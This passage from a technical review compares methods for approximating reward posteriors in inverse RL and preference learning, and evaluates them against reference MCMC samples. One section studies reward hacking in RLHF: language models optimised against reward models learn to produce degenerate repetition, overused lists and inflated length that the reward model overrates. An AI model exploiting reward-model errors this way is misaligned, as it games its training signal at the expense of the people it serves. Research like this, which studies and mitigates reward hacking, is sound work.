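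The second test covered lower bounds on the returns of five policies. As in the Beam Rider example, four are partly trained, here labelled A to D in order of training, and one is idle and always scores zero. Each bound is the VaR for the worst 5% of cases. Useful bounds should rank D above A, because D scores much more in every game, and should rank the idle policy last. The methods use different units, so only the ranking within each method matters.

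| Game | Ensemble, A | Ensemble, D | Ensemble, idle | Dropout, A | Dropout, D | Dropout, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −120 | −304 | −5,644 | −2 | 11 | −3,386 |
| Breakout | −506 | −2,140 | −95,987 | 5 | 29 | 3,912 |
| Enduro | −138 | 270 | −3,876 | 398 | 422 | 850 |
| Seaquest | −321 | −837 | −28,210 | 50 | 214 | 10,479 |
| Space Invaders | −137 | 9 | −312 | 1 | 16 | −9 |

The ensemble correctly ranks the idle policy below A and D in all five games, but wrongly ranks D below A in three of them. Dropout ranks A and D in the right order in every game, but gives the idle policy the best bound in three.

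The lengths of the games explain much of this. In Breakout, dropout's mean prediction is between 0.051 and 0.061 per time step for every policy tested, so its predicted total for a game is roughly proportional to the game's length. Better players last longer, which puts A and D in the right order. But the idle policy lasts longest, at about 100,000 steps.

The ensemble has the reverse problem. Compared with A, it subtracts about 0.4 for each additional step the idle policy plays. It subtracts almost the same for a policy trained with Bayesian REX that scored 389, and so predicts a mean return of −5,390 for it, compared with −58 for D, which scored only 43. The ensemble's warning about the idle policy in Breakout therefore seems to come from a general penalty on long games. A better estimate of the spread around the average reward would not necessarily correct these errors, because they are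 in the average itself.

MCMC sometimes made this mistake too. Bayesian REX gets the order right in Enduro and Space Invaders, but in Seaquest its bound is 842 for the idle policy and 25 for D. Its mean predictions in Seaquest also work out to 0.022 to 0.025 per step for all five policies.

The widths of the bounds aren't comparable either. Brown and colleagues subtracted each network's average prediction for policy A from all its other predictions, so the five networks agree on A's average return. A's bound of −120 in Beam Rider must therefore come from variation between games. Bayesian REX averages the features over 100 games first, so its bound reflects only uncertainty about the reward. Five networks are also too few to locate the worst 5% of reward functions, since each one makes up 20% of the ensemble.

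### An ensemble of Q-networks

Ensembles can also learn from demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) included an IQ-Learn ensemble among the baselines for QVIRL, but they don't report its results separately in their tables, and they left it out of the comparison with MCMC samples on gridworlds. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how closely an IQ-Learn ensemble approximates a reward posterior.

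*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the main part of IQ-Learn's objective does not change when all the Q-values in a state shift by the same amount. Such a shift changes the implied rewards but not the policy, and only the penalty on large rewards discourages it. Two networks in an ensemble could therefore have the same policy but imply different rewards. The size of the difference would depend on the penalty and the starting weights, whereas in an exact posterior it would depend on the prior.

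### Sampling a subspace of the weights

Bayesian inference can be applied to a limited set of directions in the weight space of the whole network, instead of to all the weights or only to the last layer. Zhou and Biyik do this in PreferenceEKF, the Kalman filter they compared with last-layer MCMC. Their standard reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units, or several thousand weights, and the method works in 200 dimensions.

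1. Train the network on eight labelled pairs and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the snapshots vary. A vector z of 200 numbers then stands for the weights θ* + Mz, where θ* is the final snapshot and the columns of M are the directions.
3. Start with a Gaussian over z that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.07 in each direction.
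4. After each new label, compare it with the predicted preference probability. An extended Kalman filter, which replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate, shifts the mean and narrows the Gaussian in the directions that affected the prediction.
5. Draw 100 values of z and convert them into 100 reward networks, which supply predictions and help choose the next question.

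Each update takes little compute because the filter doesn't reprocess old labels and its covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries. However, it treats everything outside the subspace as known. If the reward were linear, training on eight pairs could move the weights in at most eight directions, and the learner would have no uncertainty about features in which those pairs don't differ. A deep network is less restricted, but the directions still come from very little data. Random directions avoid this dependence. In Zhou and Biyik's tests on one task, random directions did worse than the snapshot directions in small subspaces and matched or beat them in larger ones.

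The width of the Gaussian also depends on the noise variance chosen for the labels. The filter treats each label as a measurement with Gaussian noise of variance 0.07, but under the Bradley–Terry model a fifty-fifty comparison has a variance of 0.25. The filter therefore gives uncertain comparisons too much weight. In the one-weight example, a single-output version with this noise level and the five rounds of approximation that Zhou and Biyik use gives a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with the exact 0.61 and 0.80. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. With a wide starting Gaussian and little measurement noise, predictions improved over the first few labels and then steadily got worse.

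#### Speed and accuracy

The 12 tasks in the main tests come from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour that includes simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. With active learning, the filter took 12 minutes per run, a five-network ensemble took roughly five times as long, and Laplace took 355 minutes. Much of the difference comes from retraining on all the data after every label. When Zhou and Biyik limited the ensemble, dropout and Laplace to the filter's computing budget, all three failed to learn the preferences.

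With their normal budgets, dropout and Laplace were still far behind the filter in predicting unseen preferences, and the ensemble was closer. The filter stayed ahead when every method used five samples, so a larger number of samples does not explain its lead. But five networks may be too few for an ensemble. In a separate scaling test, the ensemble's final log-likelihood improved from −0.52 with five networks to −0.31 with 100, compared with −0.26 for the filter with 100 samples. The results for sizes in between were erratic.

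The result for Laplace may reflect its settings more than the method. Zhou and Biyik gave it a prior precision of 1,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.03 for each weight. The data can normally only narrow this spread, so the samples had to stay close to the trained network.

They also checked whether each method's uncertainty helps it choose informative questions. Choosing questions by expected information gain led to significantly faster learning than choosing at random for the ensemble, Laplace and last-layer MCMC, with the largest gain for the ensemble, but it did not help dropout. The filter's gain was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.077), which is at best weak evidence that its uncertainty identifies informative questions. There may have been little to gain, because the filter was already nearly as good as the best alternative when questions were chosen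 at random.

#### Calibration

When a calibrated model gives a preference a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. On a simulated walking task, the filter had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the ensemble with active learning. These scores come from three runs on one of the 12 tasks. Plots that pool all the tasks also show the filter and last-layer MCMC as the best calibrated.

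All of these tests concern predicted preferences between recorded snippets. Zhou and Biyik did not compare the filter's distribution over rewards with a reference posterior, or check whether its intervals for a policy's return contain the true value.

The image-based version of the benchmark, V-D4RL, provides less evidence. The team fine-tuned a pre-trained image network on 150 labelled pairs, froze it and ran the filter in a 500-dimensional subspace of the layers on top. On three tasks, the filter predicted preferences about as well as the ensemble and better than dropout. Laplace and last-layer MCMC were too computationally demanding to include, and the team didn't report calibration or run times for images.

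Nearly all the labels were synthetic. With crowd-sourced human comparisons, no method predicted preferences well, and selecting the questions actively didn't make any of them learn faster. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators wanted different things, which a Gaussian can't represent because it has only one peak. Policies trained on the rewards learned from synthetic labels performed about equally well, even though the methods differed greatly in how well they predicted preferences.

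## Does reward-model uncertainty stop language models from exploiting reward errors?

Developers also use human comparisons to teach language models what people want. They train a reward model on the comparisons, then optimise the language model against it. Differences in reward accuracy hardly affected the final policies in Zhou and Biyik's control tasks. They matter more for language models, which can produce an enormous variety of text, because the reward model scores some of that text too highly. Researchers hope that an uncertainty estimate will flag these cases.

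### From comparisons to overoptimisation

A language reward model usually starts as a copy of a pre-trained language model. The developer replaces the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number r(x,y) for a prompt x and a response y. Training then maximises the preference likelihood, using whole responses in place of trajectories.

The trained reward model is commonly used in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model to increase the expected reward minus c times the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/c), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Overrating a response by 1 therefore multiplies its odds by about 2.7 at c = 1 and by about 22,000 at c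 = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to show why reward errors do more damage when the KL penalty is weak.

Overoptimisation means the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Choosing the highest score always favours overrated responses, but that alone doesn't make quality fall. Suppose the score is quality plus error, and the two are independent and both standard normal. The highest-scoring of 100 responses then scores 3.5 on average, half from quality and half from error, and its average quality still improves as the number of responses grows. Quality falls only if some unusual kind of response has much larger errors and makes up most of the highest scorers.

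*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Asked to name a company that gives back to its community, an overoptimised model ended up repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". Its reward model scored the response at 7.1, while a larger reward model standing in for human judgement scored it at −0.9.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

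Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus k times the variance. Suppose all five members score one response at 2, while four score another at 4 and the fifth scores it at −1. The first response gets 2 under all three methods. The second gets 3 under the mean, −1 under the minimum and 1 under the variance penalty with k = 0.5, so only the mean ranks it above the first.

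These rules need scores on a common scale, and comparisons don't provide one, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preference likelihood unchanged. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 10 higher than the others', that member has no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, correct for this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero.

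Yang and colleagues instead apply a Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. They treat the reward as linear in the adapter weights near their trained values. If g is the gradient of a response's reward with respect to those weights and Σ is their covariance, the reward has variance gᵀΣg. The penalised reward is the trained model's score minus k times this variance or its square root.

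Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ensemble rules from one formula, −c log E[exp(−r/c)], where E averages over the reward distribution. The formula approaches the mean as c grows and the minimum as c shrinks, and for a Gaussian it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2c. They set c to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so k no longer needs tuning. They recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, but it can produce scores far below those of any member. At c = 0.01, a value that Coste and colleagues used, it would give the second response above a score of −197, although no member scored that response below −1 and the exact formula gives −0.98.

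In practice people tune k, so a good policy is only limited evidence that the uncertainty estimate is accurate. If the estimated standard deviation is twice as large as it should be, the variance is four times too large, and dividing k by four gives exactly the same penalties and the same policy. Better policies, well-calibrated preference predictions and an accurate reward posterior therefore need separate tests.

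### Early experiments

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among reward models shows where they are wrong. They fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model on human comparisons of summaries, giving each copy its own randomly initialized last layer and a random half of the data. They then used the copies' disagreement to select which comparisons to label, one from every 16 candidates, until they had 4,096 labels. This worked no better than selecting comparisons at random.

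To find out why, Gleave and Irving took labels from a reward model trained on all the data, so that they knew the correct preference probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Yet the ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, even when it was trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model.

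Coste and colleagues tested optimisation using a set-up from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stands in for the human judge, and much smaller "proxy" models learn from its labels. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies of 44 million parameters on the same data with different random seeds. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement between annotators.

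With best-of-n sampling and n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's mean still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, but using the minimum or a variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with c = 0.01 eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single proxy required c = 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

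This set-up makes it easier for ensembles to do well, because random flips don't favour any particular kind of response, whereas real annotators may share a bias, for example towards longer answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

They also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly. They pre-trained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. But two models from different pre-training runs picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and dialogue.

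Pre-training the reward models separately helped. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the mean of five separately pre-trained reward models beat the unoptimised language model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model and 85.3% for the average single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the language model PaLM 2 as the judge instead, they found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

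Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace penalty with a 70-million-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling with a single proxy, the gold score eventually fell, and the penalty largely prevented this. An ensemble also did much better than a single model, and adding Laplace improved it further. They mention similar gains in reinforcement learning in their conclusion, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

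The formula for the ensemble's combined variance averages the members' Laplace variances and divides by the number of members, which assumes that their errors are independent. With five members of variance 1, this gives 0.2, but if each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the correct value would be 0.6. The formula also leaves out any disagreement between the members' central estimates.

### When every member makes the same mistake

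Eisenstein and colleagues found five unwanted patterns that reward-model ensembles didn't prevent. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half did. Summaries optimised for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, while summaries optimised for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained on single ensemble members generally showed the same patterns. The plotted results come from an ensemble that averaged its members' rewards, which does not penalise disagreement, but Eisenstein and colleagues present them as representative of the other rules for combining rewards.

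One explanation for why ensembles can miss reward errors is that their members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses. Optimisation moves far from that boundary, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the objection in mathematical form. Split each member's error into a part that all J members share, with variance S, and an independent part of its own, with variance U. Then

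variance of the mean's error = S + U/J

expected variance across members = U(J − 1)/J

The shared part doesn't appear in the second line, so disagreement can be zero however large the shared error is. No method that uses only the scores can separate the shared error from true quality, because raising a response's true quality and lowering every member's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged.

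In their tests on real reward models, four ensemble members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 between the members' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. These estimates could be too high or too low because they measured the errors against another learned reward model. That model's own mistakes look like errors shared by all the members, and any mistakes it has in common with them go undetected.

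Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the policy's true reward and the ideal at a rate of n^(−1/2). Their proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero over training runs. If the runs share a bias, a larger ensemble converges to the biased reward.

An exact posterior would correct some of these errors but not others. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so these frequencies give no reason to reward them. With a neutral prior, the posterior should include both rewards that favour lists and rewards that don't. The ensemble's confidence about lists may therefore come from poor approximation. Exact inference might not correct the error about length, because preferred summaries were slightly longer and a posterior over simple reward functions might also extend that trend too far. If the annotators overvalue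 long summaries, the likelihood is wrong, and exact inference would reproduce their mistake.

#### More varied members

One response is to make the ensemble members more different. Eisenstein and colleagues found that separate pre-training runs help, but these are expensive and did not remove the shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) mixes model families, averaging the judgments of one model each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families on answers to school-level maths problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The ensemble used prompted language models rather than trained reward models, and the average carried no penalty for disagreement, so a more cautious way of combining the scores might still work.

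Afrin and Shihab compared such rules on 120 maths questions with 32 candidate answers each. At least one candidate was correct for 44 of the questions. Choosing by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 12 of them, while the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each gave 13. A single model selected on separate data gave nine. The five-model mean gave about three more correct answers than the average single model, but the data don't show whether the cautious rules are better than the mean. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, which makes differences between the rules hard to detect.

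There is also some evidence that ensembles that need less compute are enough. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that three output heads on one shared network reached a gold reward similar to that of three full reward models. This may mean that heads provide enough diversity, or that the full models weren't very diverse either. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten heads on a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters. The heads have only 20,480 trainable weights in total, so their disagreement can't reflect uncertainty about the features they share.

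#### Other sources of caution

Another approach is to penalise unfamiliar responses even when the ensemble members agree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this in best-of-n sampling by subtracting an uncertainty estimate designed to be high for responses unlike the reward model's training data. This could catch repetitive gibberish, but it may miss the overuse of lists. About one in twelve responses in the preference data already contained a list, so a single response with a list is not unusual, although the optimised model produces them unusually often.

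Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the prior instead. They model the reward as a combination of non-negative hidden factors, with a prior that pushes most factors towards zero, and fit the distribution by variational inference. They aim to suppress accidental associations with length or style, and report less overoptimisation and better performance under distribution shift. Such a prior can reduce an error that every ensemble member shares if the error comes from a weak association in the data, but not if it comes from a consistent preference of the annotators.

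### Calibrated predictions and faithful posteriors

The largest of these comparisons on current open models, *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026), evaluated reward predictions rather than policies. It compared ensembles of output heads, ensembles of low-rank adapters, dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation. The reward models were built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for adapters and dropout. They were trained on one preference data set and tested on another, RewardBench.

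No method was consistently best. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Last-layer methods did much better when they started from a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs. Starting from such a model improves accuracy, but it also gives every ensemble member the same initial errors. In the two model sizes examined for calibration, predicted and actual preference rates differed by less than 0.1 on average for all methods. Larger models tended to be more overconfident, which reduced the benefit of scale.

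In *RewardUQ*, the error in the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01, but this measure counts only bounds that are too tight, so infinitely wide intervals would get a perfect score. A separate ranking score does penalise uncertain rankings. RewardBench also differs from the training data in ordinary ways, whereas optimising a policy favours responses that the reward model overrates. The paper did not test calibration on such responses.

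*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) connects prediction with optimisation by using reward uncertainty in GRPO. This reinforcement-learning algorithm standardises the scores of several responses to the same prompt and normally treats reliable and unreliable scores alike. On three preference data sets, the paper reports better calibration, less reward hacking and better final policies. These results are encouraging evidence for the first two claims, but they don't establish that the spread matches a posterior.

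Some methods that output a reward distribution don't estimate a posterior. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to output a mean and a variance for each response. Training raises the variance where the predicted preference is wrong and lowers it where it is right. The variance mainly captures noise in the labels, which more data wouldn't remove, and nothing forces it to grow for unfamiliar responses.

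Even the Laplace method in *RewardUQ* departs from the posterior it is meant to approximate, because it omits a factor to save computing time. The correct formula weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability. This factor is never more than 0.25, so omitting it gives the data at least four times too much weight. In directions that the data determine well, the standard deviation is then at most half of what it should be. Scaling the intervals can compensate for this on average, but not separately for each response.

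Several teams have trained better policies by accounting for reward-model uncertainty, but Coste, Eisenstein, Yang and their colleagues all used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters, and it isn't clear how far their results carry over to much larger ones. Calibration tests cover larger models, though mostly on ordinary responses. Neither those three teams nor *RewardUQ* compared their uncertainty estimates with a reference posterior.

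For last-layer methods, the comparison with MCMC should take little compute. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) apply a Laplace approximation to a head with about 512 weights on a frozen language model, to choose which pairs to ask people to compare. With a linear head, the reward has the same form as in Bayesian REX, where MCMC took minutes on a laptop.

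## How far do the approximations differ from the exact posterior?

MCMC takes little enough computation to check an approximation when the reward model has a linear last layer or the environment is a small gridworld. Nearly all the direct evidence about approximate reward posteriors comes from small gridworlds. ValueWalk can run long enough there to supply a reference posterior for comparison with a faster method that uses the same demonstrations and prior. The experimenters also choose the true reward, so they can check whether a method's distribution gives it non-negligible probability.

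### Measuring the difference

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) use five measures in their comparison of QVIRL and AVRIL with ValueWalk.

- Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Two normal distributions with equal spreads and means 0.5 apart have a distance of 0.5. Collapsing a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 to a single point at its mean moves probability by 2.4 on average.
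- The log-density of the true reward falls steeply when a distribution is both wrong and narrow. If the true reward is 2, a normal distribution with mean 0 has a log-density of −2.9 there when its standard deviation is 1, and −8.2 when it is 0.5.
- Coverage is the share of states in which the 90% credible interval contains the true reward.
- Each sampled reward also implies a probability for each of the expert's actions, so the samples give a 90% interval for that probability too. Its coverage is the fourth measure.
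- Total variation distance compares two predicted policies. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. With five actions, choosing uniformly is 0.25 away from choosing one action 45% of the time and splitting the rest evenly.

Only the Wasserstein and total variation distances need reference samples. The log-density and the two coverage measures need the true reward, which is known only in simulation.

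### A hundred random gridworlds

For each of 100 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) drew a reward for each of the 64 states from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. Episodes ended in the 10% of states with the highest rewards and in a random 10% of all states. The agent could stay put or move in four directions, and 10% of the time a random action replaced its choice. A demonstrator with β = 2 supplied five trajectories of five steps each, and ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from the posterior.

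The team helped AVRIL by giving it the transition probabilities, which the original algorithm does not use, and by tuning λ on ten further gridworlds to minimise the Wasserstein distance to ValueWalk's posterior. A real user could not tune λ this way without already having that reference posterior.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance to ValueWalk | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
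| Log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Total variation distance to ValueWalk's policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

AVRIL's intervals miss the true reward in almost half the states. If every interval were too narrow by the same factor, this miss rate would mean that the intervals were 43% of the correct width, and the log-density would be about −3.9. The actual log-density is far lower, so in some states AVRIL's distribution must be much narrower than 43% of the correct width or centred in the wrong place.

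QVIRL matches ValueWalk closely on the three measures that use the true reward, but the two distributions differ. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.49, the same as if QVIRL's spreads matched ValueWalk's exactly and every mean were off by about half a unit. Some of this distance could be sampling noise in ValueWalk. ValueWalk's distance to itself is zero by definition, but comparing two separate runs of it would show how much is noise.

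The log-densities appear to be averages over single states, since the joint log-density of 64 rewards would be around −155. The Wasserstein distances also look like single-state figures. If so, the test doesn't cover correlations between the rewards of different states, which strongly affect the spread of a policy's return.

### What the prior alone would score

A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would pass the reward coverage test. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) drew the true rewards from the same normal distribution that they gave the learners as a prior, so the prior's 90% interval contains the true reward 90% of the time by construction. QVIRL's 90.1% coverage is therefore not, on its own, evidence that it learned from the demonstrations.

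ValueWalk's coverage is slightly too low, at 88.8% with a standard error of 0.4 points. This may be because the states with the highest rewards always end the episode. The learner is given the set of states that end the episode, but the prior doesn't link them to high rewards.

The log-density hardly distinguishes the posterior from the prior either. For a reward drawn from the prior, the log-density under the prior averages −½ log(2π) − log 3 − ½ = −2.52. ValueWalk improves on this by only 0.09, because 25 demonstrated steps give little information about most of the 64 states.

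This small improvement makes AVRIL's result look worse. When the model is correct, the average gain in log-density equals the average KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. Talagrand's inequality then limits the Wasserstein distance between the two to at most 3 × √(2 × 0.086) = 1.24. AVRIL's reward distribution was 1.70 from the reference, so it was further away than the prior it should have started from.

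Tuning should have prevented this, since AVRIL returns its prior when λ is close to zero. Perhaps the search did not include low enough values of λ, or AVRIL ran with a different prior from the other methods.

Coverage has the same weakness when statisticians use it to test samplers. Simulation-based calibration checking draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the inference method and counts how many posterior samples fall below the true parameter. If the method is correct, all possible counts occur about equally often over many repetitions. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) note in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that this amounts to checking the coverage of intervals of many widths, and that the usual version cannot detect a method that returns the prior. They recommend also computing the counts for a quantity that depends on the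 data, in particular the likelihood.

One way to test an approximation without reference samples is to simulate a choice from a known reward, draw one reward from the approximation, and compare the likelihoods the two rewards give that choice, splitting ties evenly. For example, one action might be worth either 2 more or 2 less than its only alternative, with equal prior probability. A demonstrator with β = 1 who chooses once picks the better action with probability 0.88. If the method samples from the exact posterior, the true reward has the higher likelihood half the time. If it samples from the prior, this rises to 69%, because the true reward usually explains the choice and a draw from the prior often doesn't. This check would be easy to add to the gridworld experiment.

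*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) aims to correct intervals so that they are roughly calibrated, rather than only check them. Such a correction might raise AVRIL's coverage from 52% to 90%. But if it only widened the intervals, it would not recover any information about the reward that AVRIL had missed in the demonstrations.

### Wrong rewards, similar actions

AVRIL's Wasserstein distance is 3.5 times QVIRL's, yet its total variation distance is only 1.2 times as large. Large errors in the rewards can leave the predicted actions almost unchanged for two reasons.

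Boltzmann probabilities level off as the gap between Q-values grows. At β = 2, an action whose Q-value is 2 higher than its only alternative has a probability of 98%, and with a difference of 20 the probability is almost exactly 100%. A method could therefore make every reward ten times too small and still predict nearly the same behaviour wherever the demonstrator had a clear preference.

A predicted policy also averages over the posterior, which can hide errors. Suppose left is much better than right in half the samples from the exact posterior, and much worse in the other half. The averaged prediction is 50% for each action. An approximation that is sure both actions are worth the same also predicts 50%, so the total variation distance is zero, even though the approximation misses the exact posterior's uncertainty about which action is better. The interval for the action probability does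 reveal the error. It runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 under the exact posterior, but the approximation's interval is a narrow band around 0.5 that excludes the expert's real probability. This may be why AVRIL's coverage of action probabilities is only 73%.

A distance of 0.25 between two policies over five actions is not small. The paper doesn't report this distance for a policy that chooses actions uniformly, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from unvisited states, where every method's policy is close to uniform.

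The similarity also disappears when an apprentice has to act. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 100, the policy for the mean reward scores 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL. An apprentice takes the action with the highest estimated value, however small its lead, so errors that barely affect an averaged prediction can change which action it takes. For example, if a state's true reward is −1 but its estimated mean is slightly positive, the apprentice may stay there forever, for a discounted return of −10 at γ = 0.9. QVIRL also falls further behind ValueWalk in the worst 10% of posterior rewards than on average, which suggests that its tails are less accurate than its means.

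### Two 3 × 3 gridworlds

Two experiments are small enough to plot the posterior for every state, so they show what the errors look like in a way that averages over a hundred gridworlds don't.

In the 2024 ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues placed a goal with reward 10 in the top right corner and an obstacle with reward −30 next to it, in the middle of the top row. The expert started in the top left corner and went around the obstacle. The learners received 50 demonstrated steps and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on each state's reward.

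In some states, AVRIL's distributions were so much narrower than ValueWalk's that the team plotted them on an axis magnified about four times. The true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were both extremely improbable under AVRIL's posterior. The prior partly explains this for the obstacle, whose reward of −30 is three standard deviations from the prior mean, but the goal's reward is only one standard deviation away.

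AVRIL also did not assign the obstacle a lower reward than the other states. The expert never entered it, and the original AVRIL updates only the rewards of states that appear in the demonstrations. ValueWalk had access to the environment's dynamics, so it could infer from the expert's detour that the shorter route must have a low reward. AVRIL no longer made this particular error when it was given the dynamics too, and ValueWalk would make it without a model of the environment.

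The posterior from ValueWalk was visibly skewed. An expert who avoids a tile reveals that its reward is below some threshold, but not how far below. Suppose we learn from the demonstrations only that a reward is negative, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The exact posterior is then the lower half of the bell curve, with a mean of −8.0 and a standard deviation of 6.0. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts 9% of its probability above zero, where the exact posterior has none. Its 5th percentile is −17.9, compared with −19.6 for the exact posterior.

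Plots of pairs of rewards also showed strong correlations. The goal could have a negative reward only if other states did too, in which case the expert might have been heading there to escape them. Nearly all the probability lay where the obstacle's reward was lower than those of the two tiles below it, with a sharp edge that no Gaussian can reproduce. A distribution that treats states as independent can't represent either pattern.

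Bajgar and colleagues (2026) used a similar grid, with a goal worth 100, an obstacle worth −30 and a prior standard deviation of 66. They provided five trajectories and again gave AVRIL the dynamics. With λ = 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where ValueWalk's samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64. AVRIL's 90% intervals in those states were therefore less than 0.7 wide, when they should have been at least 130 wide. AVRIL returned the prior with λ = 0.1, and nearly all its variances collapsed with λ = 0.5, so none of the three settings came close to the reference.

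AVRIL's estimated state values also stayed close to zero in this experiment but still predicted the expert's actions. This fits the levelling-off described above, since a difference of a few units is enough to make one action nearly certain, even when the true rewards are in the tens.

QVIRL roughly matched the means and variances of ValueWalk's samples but missed the skew in several states. The distributions of the state values were closer to Gaussian than those of the rewards, which supports QVIRL's choice to model values and derive rewards from them. In the 2024 paper, the team considered a Gaussian inadequate for their small gridworld, but in the 2026 paper they describe the posterior as staying reasonably close to Gaussian under a Gaussian prior. The hundred-gridworld test supports the later view for 90% intervals of single rewards, but it doesn't test the tails of the reward distributions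 directly.

### Where the errors come from

For each main source of error, the table lists the methods it affects and whether the test on 100 gridworlds could have detected it.

| Source of error | Methods affected | Part of the 100-gridworld test? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed likelihood | Bayesian REX, KD-BIRL, AVRIL, QVIRL | Yes, for AVRIL and QVIRL |
| Restricted family of distributions | AVRIL, MAVRL, QVIRL, Laplace approximations | Yes, for AVRIL and QVIRL |
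| Point-estimated Q-values | AVRIL, AVA, MAVRL with demonstrations or stops | Yes, for AVRIL |
| Missing dynamics | AVRIL; ValueWalk and QVIRL when they have only expert recordings | No, every learner knew the dynamics |
| One recorded successor per action | AVRIL; ValueWalk and QVIRL in control tasks | No, learners used exact probabilities |
| Frozen features | Bayesian REX and other last-layer methods | No, each state had its own reward |

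QVIRL and AVRIL both return Gaussian distributions, and QVIRL's intervals have the right coverage, so the Gaussian shape can't be the main reason for AVRIL's failure. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to AVRIL's point-estimated Q-values, which tie its reward distribution to a single Q-function and so to a single policy, whereas the exact posterior has to cover every policy the expert might be following. This explanation is plausible, but AVRIL also treats states as independent and depends on λ, and the experiment doesn't vary these factors one at a time.

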